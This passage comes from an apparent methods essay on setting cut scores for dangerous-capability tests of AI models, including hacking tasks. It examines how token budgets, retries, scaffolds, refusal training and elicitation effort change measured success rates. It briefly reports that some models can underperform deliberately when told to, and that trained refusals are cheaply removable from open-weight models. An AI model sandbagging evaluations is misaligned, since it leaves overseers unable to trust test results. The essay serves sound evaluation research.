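at least one success in k runs with an equal share each: 1 − (1 − p(B/k))ᵏ

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs with 10 million tokens. Ten runs of 1 million tokens each are more likely to produce at least one success only if each short run has more than about a 9% chance of succeeding. At 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40%. If the task can't be done in under 4 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail.

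McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison at the full budget for each benchmark, averaging over the six models.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | At least one success in ten runs with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| TerminalBench | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| FrontierMath | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Dividing the budget among shorter runs helped most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions, where a model can finish an answer in a small fraction of the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only between 23 and 30 million tokens. Dividing the budget lowered the FrontierMath scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6's score on TerminalBench. On all five benchmarks, newer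 models tended to benefit less from dividing the budget.

Part of the HealthBench gain may not be real. A language model graded the answers, and on about a third of the submissions checked, its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.2 in either direction. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average, but taking the best of ten runs favours answers that the grader overrated. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the same grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers there.

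The chance of success also rises more suddenly with tokens in a long run than across retries. With independent short runs that each have a small chance of success, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 times as many tokens. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a long run needs to solve a particular task varies too little to fit that pattern. They approximate each task's curve with an S-shape on a logarithmic scale of tokens, where the chance of success starts near zero, rises steeply and then levels off. Because tasks need different amounts of work, averaging over many of them turns the steep rises into a smooth line.

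An Angoff judge rates one item at a time, so the steep curve for a single item affects each rating. If a borderline model needs about 5 million tokens for item C, its success rate could be near 0 at 1 million and near its maximum at 20 million. A judge who specifies the budget only to within a factor of 20 could then defend almost any probability.

Whether dividing work among a team of agents helps also depends on the kind of task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on work that splits into parallel parts, such as financial analysis. On tasks where each step of reasoning builds on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

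### Hacking tasks and human working time

AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than earlier models did.

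AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a small criminal group could afford runs that a tester trying to save money would cut short. The longest runs don't necessarily give the lowest cost per success, though. In both organisations' data, the cost per success fell at first as the cap increased, because very short runs rarely succeed. It later rose again, because long runs include many that went wrong early and never recovered. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

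The multi-step ranges show the effect of a cap most clearly. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, one of these ranges, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers have run models on it with caps between 10 and 100 million tokens. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, with larger budgets, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

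Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. For 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time people take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task that takes people ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI's illustration is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, so it is best taken as very approximate. Tasks also vary widely around the trend.

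A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a danger threshold. AISI's summary measure is the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. On a hacking task that takes an expert six hours, the same model would have less than an 80% chance of success with the smaller budget and more than an 80% chance with the larger.

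The apparent rate of progress also depends on the token cap. Over the past year of releases, the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against treating all of this as one phenomenon. A bigger job takes more work, for people as for models, and an agent that uses more tokens on it may still cost the same fraction of a human's wages. Using ever more tokens on the same job for shrinking returns is a different phenomenon. The distinction is useful to a judge because a cap of 2.5 million tokens on a 20-hour task resembles an exam that ends before anyone could have written out the answer, so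 a success rate of zero reflects the cap.

### When extra tokens do nothing

Larger token budgets do not always help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the performance of most models of that time levelled off far below their token limits. Government institutes from several countries later found a similar result on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ten attempts per task by two openly available models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The harder set, Cybench, has 40 tasks.

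Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million brought almost no further successes. The transcripts suggest this was because Model E often repeated itself. In 55% of all its runs, it restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next, and in 29% it issued the same command at least three times in a row. Model F usually gave up long before the limit. Both models' success rates had levelled off before 1 million tokens.

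A run that ends at the cap doesn't show that the cap caused the failure. The tester has to raise the cap to find out. AISI took part in this exercise as well as in the studies where budgets mattered, so the difference in results probably comes more from the models and tasks than from the methods. Seah and colleagues say that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit. Their two models solved about a tenth of the Cybench tasks or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off early on The Last Ones. A weak model's flat curve is therefore a poor guide to how a larger budget would affect a model near a danger threshold.

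Some studies measure the tokens a model used rather than the tokens it was allowed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use did not go with higher success on coding tasks, and across the fifteen agents in *ScienceIDE* the correlation between success and the amount of text written was 0.01. These findings are compatible with p(B) rising with the budget. For example, a model might solve an item within 2 million tokens in half of its runs and otherwise keep searching without success until it reaches a cap of 10 million. Its failures would use at least five times as many tokens as its successes, yet a cap of 100,000 tokens might prevent every success.

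### What a judge can estimate

If an item's curve levels off early, as the curves on HealthBench did, a judge can give the height of the plateau and ignore the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tried, there is no plateau to estimate. METR similarly notes that a test score "at the plateau" is not well defined for a curve that never reaches one.

A judge might say she means the chance of success with no token cap, but no tester can observe that chance. It exists mathematically, because a curve that never falls and can't exceed 1 must approach a limit, but the limit may not separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. For example, if an item asks for a four-digit code and the software confirms a correct guess, any model that can work through all 10,000 codes will eventually succeed. The limit is 1 for all of these models, and they differ only in how many tokens they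 need.

When an item has no plateau, a judge can usefully estimate its success probability only at a stated budget. Epoch AI reports results this way for a set of open mathematical problems. With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Dollars are easier to picture than tokens, but $300 buys more tokens as prices fall, so a judgment stated in dollars also needs a date.

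When judges are not given a token budget, their average estimate can correspond to a budget that none of them had in mind. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose two judges agree that a borderline model would perform this way, but one assumes the smaller budget and writes 0.05, while the other assumes the larger and writes 0.30. The Angoff procedure averages these to 0.175. If success rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, 0.175 is the model's success rate at 10 million tokens.

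## Tools, scaffolds and what is being judged

Two testers can run the same model on item C with the same token budget and still measure different success rates. One shows the model the source code and asks for a working exploit in a single answer. The other also provides a debugger and a private copy of the software, so the model can test each draft, read any error message and revise the draft. If the first tester measures 0.02 and the second 0.30, both can be correct because they tested different examinees, the model without these tools and the model with them. A judge who writes 0.30 for a borderline model must have one of these examinees in mind.

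### Three examinees

The narrowest thing a test can judge is the weights alone, though even that test needs software to turn text into tokens and draw the next one. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function its weights compute. They count everything else, including the temperature and the tools, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases for forgeries. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. A feature that stays the same in every test may as well count as part of the model, and they would treat a very complex scaffold as creating a new model.

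The examinee can also be the whole agent, meaning the weights together with a particular scaffold and its tools. At a given token budget and temperature, an agent has one success rate on item C, but the rate for the weights depends on the scaffold.

In the broadest case, the examinee is a person using the system. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do with it, since a model that can't create malware by itself may still enable an inexperienced programmer to do so. In a study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some using AI models and some using only the internet. The group with AI models had 4.7 times the internet-only group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, the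 success rate with AI models would be 54%.

In an invented example, item C might have these success rates:

| Examinee | Success rate on item C |
|---|---|
| Weights, answering once without tools | 0.02 |
| Agent with a debugger and a copy of the software | 0.30 |
| Novice using the agent | 0.35 |
| Security expert using the agent | 0.80 |

A tester can measure the last two rates only as frequencies across many users, because clearing the model's context doesn't clear a user's memory.

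### "Could" and "would"

In his main text Angoff asked what a person "could" answer, and in his footnote what a person "would" answer. He thought the choice of word did not matter very much. That is reasonable for an exam, because candidates want to pass, they all work under the same rules, and nobody spends two weeks rewording a question to suit one candidate. So what they could do in the exam room is close to what they would do. Chapman still finds "could" too vague and prefers "would".

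The choice between "would" and "could" matters much more for a language model. "Would" suggests the model as its developer supplies it, with default settings, ordinary instructions and training to refuse harmful requests. "Could" suggests the model under the best available elicitation, meaning a tester's use of prompts, scaffolds or further training to bring out what it can do. Suppose a model refuses item C in 95% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of the others. Its success rate is 0.03 as supplied, and 0.60 if a tester removes the refusals without otherwise affecting it. Two judges who agree on these facts could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of 20.

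Gundlach, Brown and colleagues recommend a similar division for leaderboards that rank models. A tester should use the scaffold that people will use if the goal is to predict ordinary performance, and should try several scaffolds and take the best result if the goal is to find the maximum.

Reporting only the best result from several scaffolds biases the measured success rate upward. If three scaffolds all have a true success rate of 0.30 and the tester runs each 100 times, the highest of the three measured rates will average about 0.34. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing a scaffold on one set of runs and measuring its success rate on another.

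### Success if the model tries

A judge needs a more exact definition of "could" before attaching a probability to it. A simple one is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. "Reliably" excludes a program that picks tokens at random, which has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a working exploit. "Some set of background conditions" allows for failures that have little to do with ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the alternatives.

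Harding and Sharadin argue that this definition counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer will reliably be right, but the model is only repeating a number. They therefore also require that, under some set of background conditions, the model reliably succeed when it "tries". They put "tries" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at addition.

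A tester can check whether a model is adding by changing the input. If it is, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 whatever the input fails the first check. The tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task and measures how often the rest succeed.

If a model never succeeds without trying, its success rate is a product:

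p = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

This formula fits Harding and Sharadin's account of how training and prompts work, though they don't write it themselves. For the model that usually refuses item C, the formula gives 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. They think that training a model to refuse mostly lowers the chance that it tries and leaves its chance of success given a try unchanged. Showing the model a few solved examples can raise the chance that it tries the right task. Asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success given a try. A "would" judgment covers the whole product, and a "could" judgment only the chance of success given a try, under the most favourable conditions.

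The account has trouble with a model that cannot try. If training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, we would want to say it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix borrowed from the philosophy of human abilities, which is to require that the model be reasonably likely to do something that would lead to success. Present training is not that thorough. AISI says basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from models whose weights are public.

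Harding and Sharadin say that if a filter blocks every working exploit a model outputs, the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability when deployed with the filter. The weights and the product then have different success rates on item C, and both rates are correct.

Whether memorised answers count as an ability depends on where the model will be used. On their account, a model that has memorised a test lacks the general capability, but has a specific ability in a setting where it meets only those questions. Gekker and colleagues describe a task like item C, in which a model must find a flaw in some code and use it. If the solution was in the training data, the task tests only whether the model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can discover one. A judge who doesn't know whether the flaw is public can't tell which ability to rate.

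Harding and Sharadin also leave open how reliable a model has to be, and note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability more exactly, counting a task as within a model's capability if its success probability reaches a fixed bound under a limited computing budget. The bound is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but if it were set at 0.5, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would lack the capability, even though an attacker who can recognise a working exploit would probably get one within 14 attempts. An Angoff judge doesn't need such a bound, because she gives the probability itself.

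A model may also underperform on purpose, and its measured success rate would then understate what it could do. AISI found that some models can underperform deliberately when told to.

### How much scaffolds change the result

The gap between "would" and "could" varies a great deal between models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require work such as searching the web and reading files. In one scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it starts.

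On the 86 harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only about 6 percentage points across the three scaffolds. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the difference.

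The other two scaffolds had the same tools, which makes them easier to compare. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. But on the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% when it planned first, about half its score with its best scaffold. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, yet on the harder questions the gap between scaffolds was 28 points for Opus and 22 and 26 points for the two smaller Claude models. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off. A model that already plans before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

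Gundlach and colleagues found similarly uneven effects in public results for 18 models. Switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models on GAIA, the test Starace used, and hurt others. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They caution that scaffolds designed for one benchmark may be overfitted to it and work less well elsewhere.

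The models' ranking also changed substantially on most of the benchmarks they examined. By contrast, Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga in which the ranking stayed stable across 33 scaffolds while the scores became harder to predict. A stable ranking would help someone choosing the best model, but an Angoff panel has to estimate the scores.

Elicitation takes time as well as ideas. AISI spent two weeks improving an agent for hacking tasks, which raised the agent's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points with the same model and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised scaffold to reach a 25% success rate. AISI changed the command-line tool, the instructions and the agent's design together, so the result doesn't show how much the better tool contributed. Pimpale and colleagues found a larger gap in a 2025 comparison, which Starace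 cites. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

More structure can also reduce the success rate if the token budget is small. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (*Thinking Costs Tokens*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports, through either a single call or a scaffold that plans, checks and repairs answers. They counted input tokens at a discount because these cost less than output tokens.

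| Token budget | Single call | Plan, check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the planning step left too few for an answer. A judge who assumes "the best scaffold" therefore needs to know the budget to tell which scaffold is best.

Tailoring a scaffold to one family of models doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared models' time horizons in two commercial coding scaffolds, each optimised for one family of models, and in METR's general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR repeatedly resampled its data to see which scaffold did better. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

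To check some obvious explanations, METR rescored runs in which the grading code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code, which barely changed the preliminary result. One remaining explanation is that people normally use these products interactively and check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's own scaffolds were also a fairly strong baseline, so the result doesn't show that scaffolds in general make no difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A panel can't assume that a scaffold's advantage on one kind of item will carry over to another.

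Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they still count its performance as indirect evidence about the original. If very little further training is enough for success, the original model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computation this training takes could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

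### Limits on "could"

If "could" allows any scaffold, almost every item becomes easy. Someone could put a finished exploit for item C into the scaffold's notes, and nearly any model would then succeed by copying it. The item would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Harding and Sharadin's condition excludes this case, because the model is copying an exploit rather than trying to find a flaw.

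Subtler kinds of help are harder to classify. The notes might only name the faulty part of the program, or a web search might turn up someone else's account of the flaw. AISI's improved instructions drew on a public catalogue of attack patterns, which should help on tasks the scaffold's builders have never seen. A tester can check for item-specific help by replacing item C with a new item of the same kind and seeing whether the scaffold's advantage disappears. Finishing the scaffold before its builders see any items is even simpler.

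Switching off internet access would stop the model from finding a published solution, but Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers usually have access. A tester can instead leave the search tool on and test the model on a flaw that nobody has published.

A human expert can also supply the answer. Suppose an expert finds the flaw in item C, and the model then writes a working exploit in 90% of attempts. If finding the flaw was the hard part, that 90% is the model's success rate on a much easier item. A judgment about the model should exclude the expert's help for the same reason it excludes the exploit in the notes.

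If a panel still wants to know what experts can do with the model, it also needs to know how often they succeed without it. A success rate of 0.90 with the model would mean that it adds little if experts reach 0.85 without it, but a great deal if they reach only 0.20. AISI's study of virus protocols included the internet-only group to provide this baseline.

Experts can legitimately help by building a better general scaffold, but the judge has to know how much of this work to assume. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind matches capability thresholds to measurable scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and warns that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers. If one judge imagines a criminal using a free scaffold for an afternoon and another imagines a government team working for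 a year, they could reasonably give very different estimates for the same borderline model. The question therefore has to specify the level of effort, such as AISI's two weeks, and the skill of the people doing the work.

New scaffolds can raise a model's success rate even when the effort is fixed. Suppose a judge writes 0.30 in December 2026, and a year later a new general scaffold lets the same weights succeed in 60% of attempts. If "could" covers every scaffold that will ever be built, the judge was wrong from the start, although no test available in 2026 would have shown it. If "could" covers only the scaffolds available on a stated date, 0.30 can be right for December 2026 and 0.60 for December 2027.

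The date can also be in the future. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a panel might ask what the model could do with the best scaffolds of the next two years. The judges would then have to forecast progress in scaffolds as well as rate the item, and they would need to know that.

With these limits, "could" becomes a question that a judge can answer. How likely is a borderline model to succeed on item C in one attempt, with 20 million tokens and the best scaffold that two experienced engineers can build in two weeks, without seeing the item, from the tools available on 1 December 2026? If a model that fits the panel's description already exists, a tester can hire the engineers and measure this probability.

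## How each setting moves the cut score

A panel adds up its estimates for all the items to get the cut score, so a change of settings that alters the estimates also moves the cut score. An invented five-item test shows by how much. Item C is still the task of finding and exploiting a software flaw, which the borderline model does in 30% of single attempts. Items A and B are easier than C, and items D and E are harder. Attempts are independent unless stated otherwise. All scores are expected scores, the averages a tester would approach by repeating the whole test many times.

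### One test, several cut scores

| Item | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten | One attempt with ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Cut score | 1.92 | 3.81 | 0.35 | 2.59 |

The cut scores are sums of the unrounded figures. In the second column, the borderline model fails item D ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so its chance of at least one success is 0.651. The same calculation for the other items brings the total to 3.81. In the third column, item A contributes 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, and the other four items add less than 0.01 in total.

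The last column assumes that a tenfold token budget adds one logit to every item. A logit is a unit of log-odds, so adding one multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.718. Item C's odds rise from 0.429 (0.3/0.7) to 1.165, which raises its success rate from 0.30 to 0.54 (1.165/2.165). The same change adds 0.24 to the success rate on item C but only 0.03 on item E.

In practice, a larger token budget doesn't help every item equally, as the contrast between FrontierMath and HealthBench in McFadyen and colleagues' results shows. The cut score would also be 2.59 if the extra tokens left items A to C unchanged but raised D to 0.50 and E to 0.29, perhaps because these are long tasks that the smaller cap had ended early. A panel therefore has to judge the gain for each item separately.

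The other settings can move the cut too:

- Feedback: with three independent attempts per item, the cut is 2.92. If the error message after each failure raises the odds of success by half, it is 3.23.
- Tools: a debugger that raises only item E, from 0.02 to 0.30, moves the single-attempt cut from 1.92 to 2.20.
- Refusals: if the panel rates the model as its developer supplies it, and it refuses 95% of attempts at every item, the single-attempt cut falls to 0.10.
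- Temperature: suppose a higher temperature lowers item A to 0.80 and raises item E to 0.05. The single-attempt cut falls slightly, to 1.85, but the cut for at least one success in ten rises to 4.02, because item E's chance goes from 0.18 to 0.40.

Literacy researchers have had a similar problem when testing people. The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey in the United States placed each reading task at the score where an adult had an 80% chance of success, and used these positions to set the boundaries between five levels of literacy. An average prose task was at 269 on a 500-point scale. Kolstad explains in *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* that the same task would have been at 225 if the survey had required a 50% chance, and at 205 with 35%. Requiring a lower chance would have lowered the boundaries and put fewer adults in the bottom levels, without changing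 how well anyone read. Most adults in the bottom two levels had said in the survey that they read and wrote English well or very well.

The number of attempts per item also affects the cut score in the bookmark method, which a committee used for the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005). Judges go through the items from easiest to hardest and place a bookmark at the first one that a borderline examinee would not be likely to get right, where "likely" usually means 67% of the time. On the invented test, a judge would place the bookmark at item B with one attempt per item and at item D with ten. *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) describes a version in which the cut score is the number of items before the bookmark, so it would rise from 1 to 3.

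### When judges and testers use different settings

Suppose a tester measures a weaker model, with single-attempt success rates of 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01 on the five items. Its expected score is below the matching cut both with one attempt per item (1.11 against 1.92) and with ten (3.27 against 3.81). But if the panel assumed one attempt and the tester allows ten, the tester will compare 3.27 with 1.92 and class the model as above the cut.

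The opposite mistake is worse in a test for dangerous capabilities. A model with success rates of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 is better than the borderline model on every item. If the panel set the cut at 3.81 assuming ten attempts per item, but the tester runs each item once, this model's expected score is 2.95 and the tester will class it as below the cut.

Exam boards know the first mistake as the problem of resits. The weaker model has a 29% chance of scoring at least 2 if it takes the whole test once, and a 97% chance if it takes the test ten times and the tester keeps the best result. *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted* (Huynh, 1990) shows that, under fairly general conditions, people who may retake a test whenever they fail are certain to pass eventually, whether or not they have mastered the material.

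When people resit an exam, some of the later passes are deserved, because candidates study between attempts. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, a study of British medical exams, treats separating luck from real improvement as the central problem. It compares luck to a board game in which a player needs a six to start and eventually throws one without getting any better at throwing dice. A model that starts each attempt afresh doesn't improve between attempts either, so any extra passes come from luck alone.

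Bertola (2024), in *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams*, describes how Italy relaxed its limit on university exam retakes. A 1938 law allowed students one retake a year, but the government left the matter to universities in 1989, and some degree programmes have since come to offer as many as eleven exam sessions a year. Bertola argues that plentiful retakes make a pass a less reliable sign of competence, partly because students have a reason to try their luck before they are ready.

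### When a matched change makes no difference

The weaker model stays below the cut whenever the panel and the tester assume the same number of attempts. It has a lower success rate than the borderline model on every item, and allowing more attempts raises both rates without reversing their order, so its total is also lower. The same is true if every attempt has to succeed, or if a larger budget adds the same number of logits to both models.

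Item response theory gives a more general condition. Wyse describes the test characteristic curve, which adds up the success probabilities on all the items to give the expected score at each level of ability. If a single ability determines a model's chance of success on every item, and higher ability never lowers that chance, the curve never falls as ability rises. The cut under each setting is then the expected score at the borderline model's ability. As long as the curve is rising there, models with more ability have expected scores above the cut and models with less have expected scores below it. The panel could choose any setting for which this holds, provided that the tester used the same one.

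Items can change order of difficulty even when one ability explains all the results. In the literacy survey, when "able to do" meant a 50% chance of success, underlining a sentence in a short article was slightly easier than finding a piece of information in a sports article (169 points against 171), but at an 80% chance it was harder (224 against 210). This changes the order of the items in a bookmark judge's booklet, but not the ranking of the readers.

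A matched change can still reorder the models if it helps some of them more than others. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets and over a wide range of budgets, since a comparison at one small budget can miss what newer models do with a larger one. On the scientific programming tasks described earlier, a panel that allowed ten minutes would have ranked GPT-6 Astra above Fable, and one that allowed an hour would have ranked Fable above GPT-6 Astra. Changing the temperature can also reorder models, because it may raise one model's success rate on an item and lower another's.

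### Models that change places

Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models when each is better on different items. Suppose that, on a five-item test, a specialist model always succeeds on items A and B and never on the other three, while a generalist succeeds on each item with probability 0.35.

| | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
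| Cut score | 1.92 | 3.81 | 0.35 |
| Weaker model | 1.11, under | 3.27, under | 0.01, under |
| Specialist | 2.00, over | 2.00, under | 2.00, over |
| Generalist | 1.75, under | 4.93, over | 0.00, under |

The panel and the tester agree on the settings in every column, but the specialist and the generalist always fall on opposite sides of the cut score. Allowing two attempts reverses which of them is above it. The cut for at least one success in two attempts is 2.57, and the generalist's expected score is then 2.89, while the specialist's is still 2.00. Which of them is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker can tolerate a failed attempt.

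Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common kind of training, can make a model more like the specialist. The model makes many attempts at problems, software checks the answers, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

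Success rates on individual problems help explain the reversal. In one such comparison, training left more problems with rates near 1 and fewer with low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but also more with no successes. In another experiment, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models had caught up by guessing, since wrong reasoning can produce the right number. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On one set, the starting model had given at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They saw the same reversal on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

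In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trace part of the effect to how the training assigns credit. The training compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then resumed the reinforcement learning, repeating this for three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below.

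The reversal depends on how developers train a model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model stayed about 10 percentage points ahead of its starting model on programming problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested recall of facts, the trained models were well ahead up to 64 attempts, but the gap had narrowed by 256. All these studies used small models by current standards, and a panel can't assume that a model near a danger threshold would follow any one of these patterns.

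### Items that stop separating models

A test can stop distinguishing a borderline model from a weaker one even if their ranking never changes, because both succeed on every item when given enough attempts.

| Attempts per item | Borderline model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 3.27 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 4.87 | 4.63 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

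The shrinking gap somewhat overstates the loss, because scores also vary less by chance as success on each item approaches certainty. With one attempt per item, the gap is about 1.0 times the standard deviation of the borderline model's score on a single run of the test. The ratio falls to about 0.84 with ten attempts and 0.71 with a hundred.

The loss is concentrated on the easy items. On item A, the two models are 0.30 apart with one attempt and practically equal with ten. On item D, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. Bertola gives the slope of the curve that turns a single-attempt success rate p into the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

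slope = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Retries magnify a small difference between two models where the slope is above 1 and shrink it where the slope is below 1. With ten attempts, the slope is above 1 when p is below about 0.23. If every attempt has to succeed, the easy items separate the models instead, and of the five items only A still usefully distinguishes the borderline model from the weaker one.

A single attempt can also be too few to tell models apart. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to models' success rates on mathematics problems and harmful requests, and most of the fitted distributions had a maximum success rate such as 0.01 or 0.1. On a test of five items with borderline rates of 0.01, the single-attempt cut would be 0.05. A model with rates ten times as high would have an expected score of 0.5 and would usually score zero, like the borderline model. With 100 attempts per item, the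 cut would be 3.17, and the stronger model would almost certainly score 5.

### Converting a cut score

A panel that has rated items for one attempt may later want a cut score for ten attempts. Converting each item's own success rate gives the correct cut score of 3.81, whereas converting the test's average success rate of 0.384 would give 4.96.

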